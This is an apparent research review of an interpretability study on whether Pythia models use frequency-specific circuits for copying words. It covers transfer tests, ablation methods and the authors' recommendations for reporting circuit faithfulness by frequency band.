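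The added edges probably included everything in the circuit outside the universal core, even edges that several bands share, although Bayat Makou and colleagues describe them as specific to one band. In all five models, the gain on the edges' own condition equals the whole difference between the core and the full circuit, yet they also report that edges selected in only one condition contribute almost nothing. If the added edges did include shared ones, the score measures how well whole circuits transfer, which is still useful evidence but doesn't isolate the edges unique to a band.

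The score also averages over both directions of transfer, so it doesn't show the 11-point loss in Pythia 1.4B when circuits for common words process rarer words.

Circuits did have a small advantage on their own condition, between 1.6 and 2.9 percentage points, which was significant in every model. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that resample ablation created this advantage, because it disappeared when they replaced the ablated activations with zeros. This is reasonable evidence for Pythia 160M, but zero ablation reduced the three largest models' circuits to less than 1% accuracy, leaving almost nothing to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage was no longer significant, but in those three models it was larger than with resample ablation, at 4.8 to 6.9 points. Frequency may therefore have a small real effect on the circuits.

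### A core that most bands share

The universal core performs poorly in large models because it includes only edges that appear in all five circuits. These shared edges made up 27.2% of a circuit's edges in Pythia 1.4B, compared with 73.7% in Pythia 70M.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tried a less strict rule, which kept the edges in each circuit that ACDC had selected in at least three of the five conditions. In every model above 70M parameters, these edges closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the universal core and the full circuit. Each band kept its own selection of shared edges, so the rule didn't produce a single core, but the selections overlapped much more than the full circuits did (65.6% compared with 36.6% in Pythia 1.4B).

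Edges unique to one condition look mostly like search noise. Only about 1% of them appeared in all three searches for that condition, compared with 57% to 82% of edges in the universal core. Circuits from repeated searches also worked almost equally well on one another's prompts, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

Redundancy in the model can explain how circuits with different edges do the same job. Suppose two heads carry the same information, and either alone is enough to produce the right answer. Removing one hardly changes the output, so ACDC discards it. The other is now essential, so ACDC keeps it. Slight differences between two sets of prompts can determine which head ACDC keeps, even though the full model uses both heads in the same way on both sets.

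Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether the unique edges were of this marginal kind by ranking all the edges with EAP-IG, the gradient-based method. They then took the top-ranked edges, as many as the ACDC circuit contained. Between 59% and 84% of the unique edges fell outside this group, compared with 20% to 32% of the universal core's edges.

The shared edges also include the parts expected of a general copying mechanism. In Pythia 1.4B, 25 heads attended from the end of the prompt to the target, as induction heads do, and all 25 belonged to the universal core. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the overall pattern "phantom specialization", meaning the circuits look different but show no reliable difference in what they compute.

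### Swapping activations between bands

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the full model, without relying on ACDC's circuits. They ran the model on a prompt from one band, saved the residual stream at the last position, and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band. In all four models above 70M parameters, the second run gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. Swapping between bands changed average accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points compared with swapping within a band.

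This is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it seems. The reported figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in the 70M, 160M and 410M models. After that layer, the model only converts the residual stream at the last position into scores, so replacing that stream guarantees the same output as on the first prompt, even if the model used a completely different circuit for each band. In the two largest models, only two layers remained after the swap.

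A swap partway through the copying process would be more informative. For example, a researcher could swap the records that previous token heads write and test whether induction heads can use a record for a rare word as easily as one for a common word.

### A control with a real lookup

Finding no difference between circuits is meaningful only if the method can detect one. Literal sequence copying couldn't be used to test the method, because Pythia seems to copy in only one way. When Bayat Makou and colleagues moved the target to just before the prefix, Pythia 160M never gave the right answer, and in 94.2% of cases it predicted the token that had followed the prefix.

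They therefore trained ten small four-layer transformers on the two-cue task, in which the first token tells the model either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not recall, while disabling the MLPs in those layers impaired recall but not copying. In one model, for example, disabling attention reduced copying accuracy from 100% to 0% and left recall at 100%. Disabling the MLPs reduced recall to 20% and left copying at 99%.

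Next, they applied the same search and transfer tests to these six models:

| Measure | Same rule, different searches | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Share of combined edges in common | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| Transfer | 99.9% of accuracy retained | Transfer efficiency of −0.056 |

The score is negative because, on average, adding edges from one rule's circuit slightly reduced accuracy on the other rule. If Pythia had copied common words using attention and looked up rare ones in a separate table in its MLPs, or the reverse, these tests would probably have revealed it.

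A lookup table within a shared component would be much harder to detect. The copying matrix described earlier, for example, stores a separate entry, e_i e_iᵀ, for each token. Different words would use different entries, but a head with this matrix would receive its input and send its output along the same edges for every word, common or rare, so the graph of components would look identical.

The control can't show that the method would detect such entries, because Bayat Makou and colleagues used only models whose two rules relied on separate groups of components. They excluded the seventh model because its memorized answers also depended on attention. Their results are therefore good evidence against separate routes for rare and common words, but weaker evidence against a lookup table that all the words share.

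### Scoring edges or whole components

The universal core's low accuracy depends on how strictly one scores a circuit. Suppose a head has edges to 40 later components, and ACDC selects three of those edges. Edge-level scoring gives the three selected components the head's clean activation and the other 37 its corrupt activation. Source-level scoring gives all 40 the clean activation, because the head is the source of at least one selected edge.

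In Pythia 1.4B, the universal core was right 12.4% of the time with edge-level scoring and 97.4% with source-level scoring, a difference of 85 percentage points. In Pythia 70M, the difference was 22 points.

Source-level scoring can show which components a task needs, but it can't show that the selected connections are sufficient, because the unselected ones remain active. Two circuits with the same source components will get the same source-level score even if most of their edges differ. If one band needed a connection that another didn't, this method could miss the difference.

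Edge-level scores aren't always lower, though. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports substantially higher scores on the IOI circuit from ablating edges than from ablating whole components. When the circuit's edges were also tied to particular token positions, the median score was well over 100%.

The two results are compatible because they use different measures. Copying accuracy can't exceed 100%, and in Pythia the additional connections helped. The IOI score compares the circuit's logit difference with the model's, so removing connections that work against the right name can push the score above 100%. This makes the circuit better at the task but less faithful to the model, as happened when the original IOI circuit outperformed GPT-2 small on prompts in which both names repeat. A report of faithfulness should therefore give both the score and the connections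 that remained active.

### Subject-verb agreement

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", where the model has to prefer "are" to "is". The noun nearer the verb always differed in number from the subject. Both nouns came from the same frequency band (low, medium or high), and each band had 117 pairs of singular and plural nouns.

Circuits from different bands again had different edges but transferred well, with a transfer efficiency of 94% to 99%. On average, circuits did 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points better on their own band than on the others. This advantage was significant after correction only in Pythia 410M.

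Two patterns from the copying task didn't recur. Circuits for rarer nouns weren't consistently larger, and in four of the five models, circuits for common nouns transferred better to rarer nouns than vice versa. Rarer words may therefore need larger circuits only for copying.

Agreement also differs from copying in that the answer is always "is" or "are", so the model has to recognize a rare noun but never produce it. In the copying prompts, the prefix and the target were from the same band, so the model had to do both. The results are consistent with rarer words being harder to produce, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to establish this.

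### Rare words settle later

Frequency did have one clear effect inside the model, which was that predictions settled later for rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues converted the residual stream into token scores after each layer and recorded when the predictions settled. Predictions for words in the low-frequency band settled between 78% and 90% of the way through the network, compared with 61% to 72% for words in the very-high-frequency band. The gap between the bands grew with model size, from less than half a layer in Pythia 70M to about seven of the 24 layers in Pythia 1.4B.

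This method can be misleading because intermediate layers may encode a prediction in a form that the final unembedding can't decode. A check that used a separately trained conversion for each layer still showed the delay in all five models, although it shrank by about a quarter in Pythia 1.4B.

The cause of the delay is unclear. Differences in the length of the token embeddings didn't explain it. Late MLPs contributed slightly more to the answer for rarer words, which could mean that they add stored information about those words. But in the four larger models, the shares contributed by attention and MLPs differed by no more than 2.5 percentage points between bands. A single rule could also cause the delay if it takes longer to produce a clear answer from less distinct inputs. In either case, the model can use the same edges for every word without processing every word the same way.

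### Why accuracy was nearly flat

Before searching for circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how well the full models copied words from each band:

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 30.1% | 40.0% | 50.2% | 67.0% |
| Pythia 160M | 92.9% | 95.7% | 96.0% | 96.9% |
| Pythia 410M | 98.2% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Pythia 1B | 97.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
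| Pythia 1.4B | 95.9% | 97.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |

The effect of frequency was large and statistically significant only in Pythia 70M. This seems to conflict with Niu and colleagues' finding that Pythia models of every size were worse at copying tokens with higher tokenizer indices.

Part of the disagreement comes from the use of correlation, which can be strong even when the effect is small. In Pythia 1.4B, accuracy rises by only 3.5 points from the low band to the very high band, but the correlation between accuracy and the order of the bands is 0.97.

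The tokens differed too, because Niu and colleagues' index ranges included fragments, capitalized words and other scripts. The 703 matched words per band exclude these, but may also exclude many of the tokens a model is most likely to fail on.

Matching the words did not remove the frequency effect completely, however. It returned when Bayat Makou and colleagues used shorter prompts containing four words followed by the first two again, as in "lamp river seven cloud lamp river". The model had to continue with the third word. These prompts give less evidence that the text is repeating:

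| Model | Low band, short prompt | Very high band, short prompt | Low band, after two examples | Very high band, after two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 43.4% | 55.7% | 63.0% | 75.7% |
| Pythia 410M | 68.0% | 78.1% | 90.7% | 92.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 79.0% | 85.5% | 88.1% | 89.0% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 68.9% | 86.8% | 96.0% | 98.2% |

In Pythia 1.4B, the accuracy gap between frequency bands was 17.9 points on the short prompts, but it fell to 2.2 points when two completed examples of copying came first. The longer prompts in the main experiment probably hid much of the frequency effect in the same way, by making the task so easy that accuracy approached 100% for every band.

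The circuit comparison is less conclusive because, in the four larger models, Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for separate circuits on prompts where frequency hardly affected the answers. On the short prompts, they measured accuracy but did not extract circuits. A model might use one circuit when the repetition is obvious, but depend more on associations with particular words when it isn't. Pythia 70M, the only model with a large frequency effect in the main experiment, also had the lowest transfer efficiency. That could indicate some specialization, although they suspect that the model's poor performance made the search noisier.

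### Differences within the same edges

ACDC keeps or removes each edge for the whole prompt. If one band needs an edge at the start of the repeated prefix and another needs it at the end, both circuits contain the same edge. This assumes that a circuit works the same way at every position, an assumption Haklay and colleagues criticize.

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked how the estimated importance of each shared edge was spread over the five words of the repeated prefix. The distributions were slightly more alike within a band than between bands. Average similarity differed by 0.002 to 0.006 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, but the difference was statistically significant in every model. They did not test circuits with separate edges for each position, so it is unclear whether this difference affects the answers.

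Specialization could also occur among the neurons inside an MLP, which ACDC treats as a single component. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) reports a group of highly influential neurons for rare tokens, with no counterpart for common ones. These neurons are spread through the network, and rare tokens reach them through ordinary attention. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) also found that such neurons do not sit close together and that attention does not selectively send rare tokens to them.

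These findings fit well with rare and common words sharing edges between components, since a rare word can activate particular neurons without taking a separate path to them. They also suggest that the model may not compute the same thing for every word that uses the same circuit. Influential neurons aren't necessarily entries in a lookup table, though, because one neuron could help with many rare words.

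The separate analysis of the very low band also found broad transfer, with transfer efficiency between 92% and 96% in the models above 70M. But circuits from the other four bands didn't always work well on these words. In Pythia 1.4B, they kept an average of 85% of the dedicated circuit's accuracy, and the worst kept only 61%. With just 97 words and no matching for length, it is hard to tell whether frequency caused the weaker results.

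### Reporting faithfulness by band

A single faithfulness score can't reveal whether a circuit works equally well on rare and common fillers. An analyst could report the results by band as follows:

1. **Describe the fillers.** Count them in the model's actual training data if possible. Give the limits of each band in total occurrences, the number of different fillers, and any matching for length, capitalization or word type. Keep some fillers from every band out of the search.
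2. **Measure the full model first.** Include prompts that are hard enough for accuracy to stay below its ceiling, since an effect of frequency may be invisible on easy ones.
3. **Repeat the search.** Choose the threshold on a mixed control condition, then search at least three times in each band. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least five searches for models with a billion parameters or more. Add a comparison at equal circuit sizes.
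4. **Test every circuit on every band.** Use edge-level scoring and state the type of ablation. Give the raw accuracy or logit difference for the model and the circuit, as well as the ratio between them.
5. **Compare circuits on the same test words.** Report how much worse a circuit from another band does than one from the same band, separately for each direction. Use the difference between repeated searches on one band as the baseline for noise.
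6. **Check that the tests can detect a difference.** Run them on a model that is known to use separate mechanisms, ideally including one in which both mechanisms share components.

In Pythia 1.4B, circuits found on words from the low and medium bands kept 86% of the full model's accuracy on those words, while circuits from the high and very high bands kept 74%. On the more common words, their own circuits kept 91% and circuits found on rarer words kept 93%. The figures for each band are important because an analyst who searched and tested only on common words would have reported a faithfulness of 91%, with no sign that the circuit was missing connections that matter for rarer ones.
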